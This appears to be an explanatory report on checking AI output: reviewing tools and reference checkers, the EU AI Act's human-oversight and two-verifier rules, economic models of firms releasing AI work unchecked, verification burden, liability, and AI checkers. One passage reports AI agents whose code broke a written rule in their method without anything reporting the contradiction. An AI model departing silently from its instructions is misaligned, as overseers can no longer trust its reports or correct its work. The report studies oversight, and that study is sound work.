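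Authors then decide how to use their time. Suppose an extra day of experiments adds two points to a paper's expected score, while a day spent polishing the prose and tuning a benchmark result adds three, but only if reviewers don't verify the paper. If reviewers verify half of all papers, the day of polishing adds 1.5 points on average, so experiments are the better choice. If they verify only a quarter, polishing adds 2.25 points and is the better choice. You et al. show that if polishing raises the expected score more than even the first hour of real research, an author who cares only about the score will do no real research.

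They conclude that a conference's reputation is a poor guide to its present condition, because the conference earned it when reviewers could check more. The argument is plausible, but the model has not been fitted to data from any conference. It also assumes that verification reveals a paper's exact value and that authors want only a high score. Many authors also care about their reputations, and ICLR tries to use this by publishing authors' names after the decisions, even on rejected papers.

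Real references could become another surface signal. Authors who know that a conference runs a reference checker can run one first and replace whatever it flags. This would remove the invented references without requiring the authors to read the works they cite, and a reviewer might take a clean report as a sign of careful scholarship.

### Evidence instead of scores

Many developers of AI reviewing tools train them to predict the scores human reviewers would give. You et al. object that those scores already reflect hurried judgements, and that a tool that reproduces them adds more scores without adding any checking. They want AI to act as an auditor that looks for faults and produces evidence a person can inspect.

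Meiklejohn's own research suggests what such evidence could be. He had AI agents study recordings of improvised music, using a written method that included a warning against dividing the music into fixed ninety-second sections. The agents' code divided it that way anyway, and nothing in the system reported the contradiction. A score for the finished report would not have revealed this. An auditor that showed the rule beside the line of code that broke it would have let him confirm the problem quickly.

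How a reference checker presents its results matters. RefChecker flagged 68 references in the July test, and 36 of them were sound. A conference that treated every flag as proof of an invented reference would have punished many innocent authors. If the checker shows the closest database record beside each flagged reference, a person can dismiss most false alarms in a few minutes. ICLR used its software in roughly this way.

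Dismissing a false alarm takes much longer when the alleged fault is in an experiment or an argument. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether AI systems can find significant errors in scientific manuscripts. REPRO-Bench, also from 2025, tests whether they can judge if social-science results are reproducible from the supplied data and code. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes results on such tests as poor. The systems missed many errors, and many of those they reported were not real.

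Those results probably understate what current models can do. Newer systems have had some success with narrower tasks, such as flagging false statements in reviewers' comments or translating an author's theorems into Lean. But general models can still get simple facts about a paper wrong. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 labelled nearly half of all genuine citations as hallucinated. The proposal by You and colleagues is therefore practical now for faults that a person can confirm quickly. For deeper faults, an auditor that raises many false alarms could use up the reviewing time it was meant to save.

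### Moving the cost of checking to authors

Making authors do more of the reference checking is easy to defend. They should already have read the sources, and automated scans are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four US cents each. An author can also resolve a false alarm about a translated title immediately, while an area chair has to search for the article.

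Ma wants to extend this to the argument of a paper. An author knows which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, but then turns them into continuous prose. Every reviewer and every later reader who wants to check the result has to work out the structure again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a *blueprint*, a diagram that lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and marks which ones support or contradict one another. A reviewer could then check one link without reconstructing the whole argument. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small pieces before writing it in Lean, but no program can certify the links in an ordinary scientific argument.

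Ma accepts that a blueprint takes expert judgement to build, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many people use it. Suppose it takes an author 10 hours and saves each verifier one. Four reviewers and an area chair would save only five hours in total. If a conference accepted 27% of papers, as ICLR did, and each accepted paper later had 20 careful readers, blueprints for 100 submissions would take authors 1,000 hours and save verifiers 1,040. The net saving would be larger if researchers reused the blueprints from rejected papers elsewhere, and smaller if few people read the accepted papers closely.

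Even if the benefits outweighed the work overall, authors would do the work and other people would get most of the benefits. A large laboratory can give the job to an assistant, while a doctoral student working alone has to take the ten hours from research. Researchers new to a field would also find it harder to guess which assumptions a reviewer expects them to state. The requirement could therefore discourage careful authors who have little money or help, though it is meant to discourage careless papers.

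Authors could ask an AI system to draft the blueprint, which would reduce that inequality, but a careless author could submit the draft unread. Ma argues that better AI will not solve the wider problem by itself, because paper mills and low-effort authors will exploit any system that rewards plausible work. A blueprint can also be plausible but wrong, though it would still be easier to check than prose if someone had time to check it.

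A conference could reduce the burden by asking for a blueprint of only the one or two claims a paper depends on, and only after a reviewer raises a specific doubt about them. Authors whose papers are rejected for other reasons would then not have to make one.

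## The European Union's rules on who may oversee high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must design high-risk ones so that people can oversee them. *Deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, must appoint competent overseers. Neither duty applies before December 2027.

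### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first is that the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU safety law before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second is that the system's use is listed in the Act's Annex III. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says the list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that scores exams or sorts job applicants' CVs is therefore high-risk, while software that formats a consultant's footnotes or looks for flaws in curl probably isn't, even if it makes many mistakes.

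A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

A deployer can't avoid the rules by having someone approve every output. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

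### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the main rule on oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to do five things, shown here with invented examples for software that sorts CVs.

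| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that it handles career breaks badly, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone from one university |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that recruiters tend to accept its ranking without reading the CVs |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
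| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it | Interview an applicant whom the software rejected |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it | Halt a batch of automatic rejection letters |

The second item mentions automation bias, but being aware of the bias is weak protection against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that it persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also had years of training. A provider might satisfy this item with an on-screen warning while overseers go on accepting wrong outputs, though a regulator could still object that nobody was overseeing the system effectively.

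The powers to interpret and override can also make decisions worse. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, as they did in the experiments on factual claims. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An override rate therefore shows only how often people disagree with a system, and their overrides may make its decisions worse.

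### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't define "separately", and it doesn't expressly forbid the second verifier from seeing the first one's verdict, or either of them from seeing the software's confidence score.

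That matters because a second verifier helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. Suppose each verifier wrongly approves 10 per cent of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, the first approves 100. If the second is no more likely than usual to be fooled by those 100, they approve 10, and 1 per cent of the false matches get through. But both verifiers may share a bias, such as trusting the software or struggling to tell apart faces from an unfamiliar ethnic group. The second might then approve about 90 of the 100, and about 9 per cent would get through.

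For two verifiers with the same error rate *m*, the general formula is

*chance that both approve a false match* = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two verifiers' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both verifiers always make the same ones. If *m* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, the result is 5.5 per cent.

The benefit also depends on how many of the software's matches are false. According to Green, the police chief of Detroit admitted that his department's face recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The Act does not apply in Detroit, but the figure is useful as an example. Suppose a system with that error rate produces 1,000 matches, of which 960 are false and 40 are true, and each verifier also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the true ones.

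| Who checks | False matches approved | True matches approved | Share of approved matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 96 | 36 | 27% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 10 | 32 | 77% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 53 | 34 | 39% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.9 | 87 | 36 | 29% |

Two independent verifiers greatly improve the results, though almost a quarter of the identifications they confirm are still wrong. If their mistakes are strongly correlated, the deployer gains almost nothing by paying for a second verifier.

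Deployers can try to make the mistakes less alike by having verifiers judge before they see the software's answer. For a face match, each verifier could pick from several similar faces without knowing which one the software had chosen.

#### Exceptions for police and border agencies

EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the rule may cover little in countries that adopt the exception.

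Police who are exempt from the rule still face other limits, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. To search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

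Police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects "solely" on the system's output. This is a much weaker protection than two separate checks. Green points out that, read literally, rules against solely automated decisions let an organisation comply by adding a person who approves everything.

### What counts as a competent overseer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of every high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A qualified verifier needs knowledge, access, time and authority. The article lists authority, and competence and training cover knowledge, but access and time are covered only if they count as support.

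Neither article defines competence or requires a particular qualification, licence, test or amount of experience. They also set no maximum caseload, minimum time per decision or acceptable rate of missed errors. Some flexibility is sensible in a law that covers both surgical robots and exam scores, and the word "necessary" lets a regulator expect more for more demanding work. But a deployer can't tell in advance whether it has done enough.

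Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a day and assigns one well-trained recruiter to oversee the software that sorts them. With 300 minutes available, the recruiter has 18 seconds for each application. A regulator could argue that the necessary support includes enough time to read a CV. The employer could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources.

Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, organisations have a separate duty to support the development of their staff's *AI literacy*, or knowledge of how to use AI. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, so this duty doesn't settle who is qualified to oversee high-risk AI.

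Article 26 also gives deployers duties that could reveal poor oversight. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, an employer can see how often its recruiters disagree with the software. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the recruiters aren't checking properly, so the employer would have to recheck some accepted outputs to find out which.

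### When the duties start, and the missing guidance

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

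The rules will cover systems already in use by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts using CV-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without a duty under the Act to appoint a competent overseer, as long as the software's design doesn't change significantly.

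The postponement was partly due to a delay in writing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Authorities presume that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it conforms to the matching official standard, so a standard on oversight could supply some of the detail missing from the articles. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

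The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that human oversight is among the subjects it asked the European standards bodies to cover. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help providers more than the employers and agencies that have to staff the oversight.

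The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply both articles. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance is to follow. Until that guidance appears, deployers have to decide for themselves how many cases one person can oversee.

### Green's objection

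More detailed guidance would not fully address the objections of Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of algorithms in government, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. He concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to adopt.

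Green's first point rests partly on his argument that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. Yet government agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green illustrates the second point with *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to guard against them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because judges have no reason to consult scores that may never change a sentence. If scores may change sentences, he argues, the court should have examined whether COMPAS was accurate enough and appropriate for sentencing.

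Oversight can also shift blame onto the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system known to be less accurate on Black faces.

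#### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, considering how accurate it is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve. Researchers would first test members of the public, who are quicker and cheaper to recruit, and then the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the results and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology before a department uses it.

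Such an experiment could be small for the two-person rule. An agency could mix 200 known false matches into its verifiers' usual work. If each verifier approved 10 per cent of them and their mistakes were independent, both would approve the same false match in only about two cases. If they shared a strong bias, this would happen in about 18 cases.

Some of the evidence on oversight is encouraging. Green mentions a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Requiring proof first also has a drawback, because the agency keeps making decisions as before in the meantime, and Green accepts evidence that algorithms can be more accurate and fairer than officials.

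Green's charge that oversight legitimises bad systems also applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a law that permits any algorithm as long as a person signs off. The Act bans some uses and sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, including on accuracy and data quality. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after those requirements are applied. But it doesn't meet Green's central demand, that someone test before a system goes into use whether the assigned overseers catch its errors.

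### Responsibility and appeal

Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of Green's evidence and still want an identifiable person who can explain each decision, reverse it and answer for it. An appeal may also be easier to judge well than a routine output, because the person affected can supply facts that the system never had. An official who receives a doctor's letter or proof that a suspect was abroad doesn't need to predict better than the algorithm to judge the appeal.

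Articles 14 and 26 provide only part of this. Deployers that use AI for decisions about people in the Annex III areas must tell those people, but Article 26 doesn't require them to name the overseer. Neither article creates a right of appeal. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human review of some decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing. Appointing an overseer who takes part in every decision could therefore remove that right, though regulators have warned that approving outputs without really reviewing them doesn't count as human involvement. Green adds that a right to review relies on people whom a decision has already harmed to seek that review. Many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it.

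A named overseer can also become a scapegoat. Green would hold overseers less accountable when nobody could reasonably expect them to do the task. Article 26 offers some support for this, because it requires the deployer to provide overseers who are competent and supported. When the recruiter with 18 seconds per application misses an error, the employer may have broken the law if regulators count time as part of that support.

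## An economic model of releasing work unchecked

The AI Act will require employers to appoint competent overseers, but leaves employers to decide how much checking to pay for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain that decision by comparing the cost of producing work with the cost of checking it. They predict that firms will release more and more AI-generated work unchecked, especially when the errors harm someone else. Their model is theoretical and has no measured values for its main quantities, so its predictions depend on whether its assumptions are right.

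### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The *cost to automate* is what a firm pays for an AI system to do a task. It falls as computing power and the knowledge available to the system grow, and the firm automates the task once the cost drops below a worker's wage. The *cost to verify* is what the firm pays for a person to confirm that the result is right:

*cost to verify* = verifier's wage × feedback delay ÷ verifier's experience

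The feedback delay, the time before the real outcome becomes known, is milliseconds for a programming error that stops code from compiling and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay in the cost of checking, not just the hours spent reading, because the verifier remains responsible for an error until it is discovered. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it.

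But experts are scarce and charge more. If a verifier with twice the experience earns three times the wage, the cost of verification rises by half. A firm can buy more computing power quickly, whereas people need years to gain experience.

The formula suits an investment better than a footnote, where the cost of checking depends mostly on reading time and access to the source.

Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can check at a price the firm would accept. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can affordably check 50. The gap is 10 tasks. But if only 30 tasks are in both groups, firms could automate 30 others that people can't affordably check. The size of this last group matters more than the gap because these are the tasks firms are tempted to release unchecked.

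One of their examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued homes. The case illustrates the danger of slow feedback, since a buyer may not discover it overpaid until it tries to sell. But Zillow bore large losses itself, so the case doesn't show what happens when other people bear them.

### Release at once, check part or check everything

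A hypothetical firm sells AI-written reports on the condition of houses. Each report earns $100 before the costs of errors and checking. Five per cent of reports contain a serious error, which costs somebody $1,000. A human check costs $30, plus $10 for the delay, and catches 90 per cent of errors. The firm's software picks out the riskiest fifth of reports, which contain 60 per cent of the errors.

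| Choice | Checking and delay, per report | Expected harm, per report | Net gain, per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Check the riskiest fifth | $8 | $23 | $69 |
| Check everything | $40 | $5 | $55 |

Checking the riskiest fifth of reports is best here. It catches 54 per cent of the errors (90 per cent of 60 per cent) for a fifth of the cost. If the firm chose the same number of reports at random, it would gain only $51 per report, so partial checking is worthwhile mainly because the software can identify the riskiest reports.

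If an error costs less than about $300, the firm should release every report immediately, without checking. Between $300 and about $1,780, it should check the riskiest fifth, and above that it should check everything. Above $12,000, the firm loses money even with full checking, so it should stop selling the reports unless it can find a better check.

With harm back at $1,000, releasing at once becomes the best choice if delay costs more than $105 per checked report, as it might for a warning that loses most of its value within a day. Checking everything would be best if checking and delay together cost less than $22.50 instead of $40.

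#### When the firm does not pay for the harm

These calculations include everyone's losses, but a firm usually considers only its own. Suppose the firm pays 20 per cent of the harm and house buyers pay the rest. It then keeps $90 per report if it checks none, $87.40 if it checks the riskiest fifth, and $59 if it checks them all. It therefore stops checking, which earns it $2.60 more per report than checking the riskiest fifth and costs buyers $21.60 more.

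If errors are more serious and cost $5,000 each, checking everything yields a net gain of $35 per report, while releasing at once yields a net loss of $150. A firm that pays only 5 per cent of the harm would still release at once, because it would keep $87.50 per report.

Catalini and colleagues argue that competition makes this worse. If buyers can't tell checked reports from unchecked ones, they won't pay more for the checked ones, and the firms that check lose business. A firm that depends on its reputation has more reason to be careful, but reputation is a weak safeguard if errors take years to appear. Unchecked work can also take up other people's time, as it did for the volunteer maintainers who had to check AI-written reports.

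### How much an organisation can check

The example assumes that the firm can hire as many verifiers as it wants. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, considers what happens when it can't. Gan's formula for the share of work that an organisation can check is

*share checked* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *human coverage*

Here *m* is the share of checking that software can do, and *human coverage* is the share of the remainder that people have time for, capped at 1. If software can do 20 per cent of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, the organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the work doubles and the staff stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40 per cent. If software can do all the checking, as a compiler does for some errors, the total stays at 100 per cent however much work arrives.

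The formula leaves out the quality of the checks. Gan found that reviews at the ICLR conference had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but had become shorter since 2022, and that reviewers had become less confident. Pressure may therefore weaken checks before it causes any to be skipped, and a manager who counts only completed reviews wouldn't notice.

#### Where future verifiers gain experience

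People often learn to judge work by doing it. A junior lawyer who drafts contracts learns which clauses cause trouble, and later applies that to checking other people's drafts. If AI does the drafting, firms may hire fewer juniors and eventually run short of experienced verifiers. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*.

Gan points out that the shortage would appear only after a delay, because today's senior staff have already been trained. As an invented example, suppose firms halve their hiring of juniors, a junior takes ten years to become a senior verifier, and 3 per cent of senior verifiers leave each year. The number of senior verifiers would not change for the first ten years, and after twenty it would have fallen by only about 13 per cent. Restoring junior hiring then would have no effect for another ten years. Gan says the prediction is still untested.

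Some evidence suggests that firms are already hiring fewer juniors. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers after late 2022. In another study, junior employment fell by about 9 per cent at firms that were recruiting people to introduce generative AI, mostly because they slowed hiring. But a third study found that much of the apparent effect of AI on hiring disappears after accounting for remote work. Gan's own test found no effect on employment at entry age, though it could not measure hiring directly.

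Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on realistic simulations instead. They concede that if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can probably learn the task from it too. Simulations might still prepare people for known kinds of error, but they would be less useful for the unfamiliar errors that most need an expert.

When experts correct an AI system's work, they also create training data that helps the system replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the *codifier's curse*. It is bad for the experts' wages, but if the system learns to avoid or catch those errors, society needs fewer experts to check for them. The danger is that the supply of experts shrinks faster than the need for them.

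### Why greater accuracy may not reduce the burden

More accurate AI systems make fewer errors per item, but people may also use them to produce more items. Suppose the error rate of the house reports falls from 5 to 1 per cent. If each error does $1,000 of harm, releasing every report unchecked is now the best choice even if the firm pays for all the harm, because it gains $90 per report, compared with $87.40 if it checks the riskiest fifth. The number of errors that get through falls from 23 to 10 per 1,000 reports. But if the firm also triples its sales to 3,000 reports, 30 errors get through, so the total rises even though each buyer faces a lower risk.

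*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) divides the work on each item into deciding what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgement. Better accuracy mainly reduces the work of judging. The work of acting can grow because more items are accepted and need a response, as curl's maintainers found when the reports they received became accurate.

Naito also calculates that if the total work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of verifiers postpones the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a much larger effect. These results assume steady growth, and Naito has not fitted them to any institution. If checking tools improve faster than the work grows, verifiers may never fall behind.

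#### Paying people to look for rare errors

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies automated decision aids, compares checking AI output to airport security in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect to find nothing.

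A field experiment found a similar effect with AI advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, either without AI or with AI of varying quality. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI.

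Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI errors become rarer, a worker who is paid for accurate results gains less from checking for errors. Suppose carefully checking an item costs the worker $2 worth of effort and catches 80 per cent of AI errors. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking corrects 8 per cent of results. The worker must therefore be paid at least $25 for each correct result to make checking worthwhile, because 8 per cent of $25 is $2. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the minimum rises to $250, and at 0.1 per cent, to $2,500.

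Firms are unlikely to pay that. According to Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, they may instead delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Wharton also suggests making AI predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know when to be alert.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem. More complicated schemes may slow the rise in pay, but pay still rises without limit as the AI's errors approach zero. They propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. If the firm in the example plants errors in 5 per cent of items, a $50 bonus for each one caught is enough. Workers who catch 80 per cent of them earn an average of $2 per item, however rare the AI's own errors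 are. The planted errors must look like real ones, or workers will learn to find only the planted ones.

The theory assumes that people work only for money, which is too pessimistic about many doctors, lawyers and volunteers. Inattention also matters less when the AI is very accurate. An unsupervised system that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time lets through fewer errors than one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time and has a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of its errors. Rising pay is therefore mainly a problem where even rare errors do great harm. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that rewards for checking improved the joint results of people and AI but increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

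### How much time people spend checking at work

Feigh uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She argues that checking is hard partly because, while a writer usually knows when a draft is finished, a verifier doesn't know whether any errors remain.

The best-known study Feigh cites is a randomised trial of experienced software developers. Their tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, though they believed they had been faster. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and the 19 per cent figure covers all the time spent on each task, so it doesn't measure checking time separately. Feigh also cites research that found productivity gains in office work, and she concludes that the evidence does not establish a universal verification "tax". Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled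 With Errors*, reported Feigh's article under a headline saying that errors were erasing any productivity gains, which goes well beyond what Feigh wrote.

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, tried to update it from August 2025. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, a post on a website for programmers, ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, while 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

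Surveys more often find that people save time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69 per cent of participants said they spent less time overall on six development tasks, although their work shifted towards verification. These savings are self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about their own speed. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) also found substantial savings, but people who reported saving more time did not report producing more.

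Time that one person saves can also be lost elsewhere in an organisation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers who wrote more code with AI while their companies delivered software no faster. Slow checking is one possible reason, but delays in planning or coordination could have the same effect.

#### The limit that checking places on time savings

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's study of AI on professional tasks, supplies figures for the time that expert review takes. Lijo uses them to calculate how much faster an expert could work. On average, a task takes an expert 404 minutes without AI. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing it takes 109. Graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average time is

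4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = about 360 minutes

The expert therefore works only 1.12 times as fast with the AI as without it, although the AI writes about 90 times as fast as the expert. If 80 per cent of drafts were acceptable, the expert would work about twice as fast. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would work at most 3.56 times as fast, because each draft would still need review.

That is a large saving, and the calculation may understate it, since correcting a draft is often quicker than starting again. But the calculation assumes that the review catches every unacceptable draft, and grading time is only a proxy for real review time.

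Checking can take up a larger share of the work without taking more time. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, report from an industry panel that reviewers used to do about 20 per cent of the work on a document and now do more than 80 per cent. Suppose a report once took eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, reviewing rises from 20 to 80 per cent of the total but still takes two hours. The reviewer has more work only if more reports arrive or each one needs more correction, and the panel described both.

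Many people avoid the burden by not checking. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often these employees did so or whether the task mattered. A study that measures only the time AI users spend could count a skipped check as a productivity gain, even if a colleague later has to correct the error.

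### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In the house-report example, a firm that had to pay the full $1,000 for each error would check the riskiest fifth without being told to. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless, along with compulsory insurance and records that let an outsider trace what happened.

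Liability works best when the victim can identify the error, prove that it caused the loss and find a firm that can pay. It is weaker when the harm takes years to appear or is spread thinly over many people. It can also make firms too cautious if they pay for errors but don't share in the benefits of speed. A software supplier might delay a fix to avoid being sued, even though its users would be safer with an imperfect fix today.

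Insurance helps when one large error could bankrupt a firm, because the victims would still be paid. But it can remove the firm's reason to check. Suppose an insurer charges the house-report firm a fixed $23 per report, the expected harm when the firm checks the riskiest fifth of its reports. If the firm stops checking, it saves $8 per report, and the insurer's expected claims rise to $50 per report. The insurer therefore has to inspect the firm's checking or adjust the price when errors increase.

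Catalini and colleagues expect some AI companies to sell insured results instead of software alone. Such a company would need enough money to cover failures, and it would need good records of past errors to price the risk. They warn that a few large firms might employ most of the best verifiers, leaving everyone else with poorly checked work.

### Using AI to check AI

Automatic checking could lower the cost of checking and ease the shortage of people to do it. Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence if the checker and the producer share weaknesses. A flaw that leads an AI system to write a false statement may also lead an AI checker to approve it.

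Suppose the house-report firm replaces its human verifiers with an AI checker that costs $1 per report and causes no delay. If the checker misses 10 per cent of errors, the net gain is $94 per report, far better than any of the human options. If it tends to overlook the same errors as the writer and misses 60 per cent, the net gain is $69, the same as when people check the riskiest fifth of reports. So even a checker that misses most errors can be worth using when errors do moderate harm.

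Releasing work unchecked becomes dangerous when errors are costly and the firm doesn't know how many the checker misses. If each error costs $5,000, a firm that believes the checker misses 10 per cent of them would expect to gain $74 per report. If the checker actually misses 60 per cent, the firm would lose $51 per report, whereas it would have gained $35 by having people check every report.

Naito correctly objects that an AI checker would itself need checking, but so would a human one, and an organisation can test either with planted errors. It could also use an AI checker from a different developer, though two systems trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes. Running a program or confirming a proof in Lean is safer, because the result doesn't depend on a language model's estimate of what is plausible.

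An error rate that is acceptable at first may also become too high as a search for new results gets harder. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show this for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check and learn from them. Suppose a checker approves every true result and 1 per cent of false ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are true and new, and the rest are false, it approves 1,000 true results and 90 false ones. Later, when the easy discoveries are gone and only 50 of 10,000 candidates are true and new, it approves 50 true results and about 100 false ones. About two-thirds of the results it approves are now false, even though its error rates have not changed.
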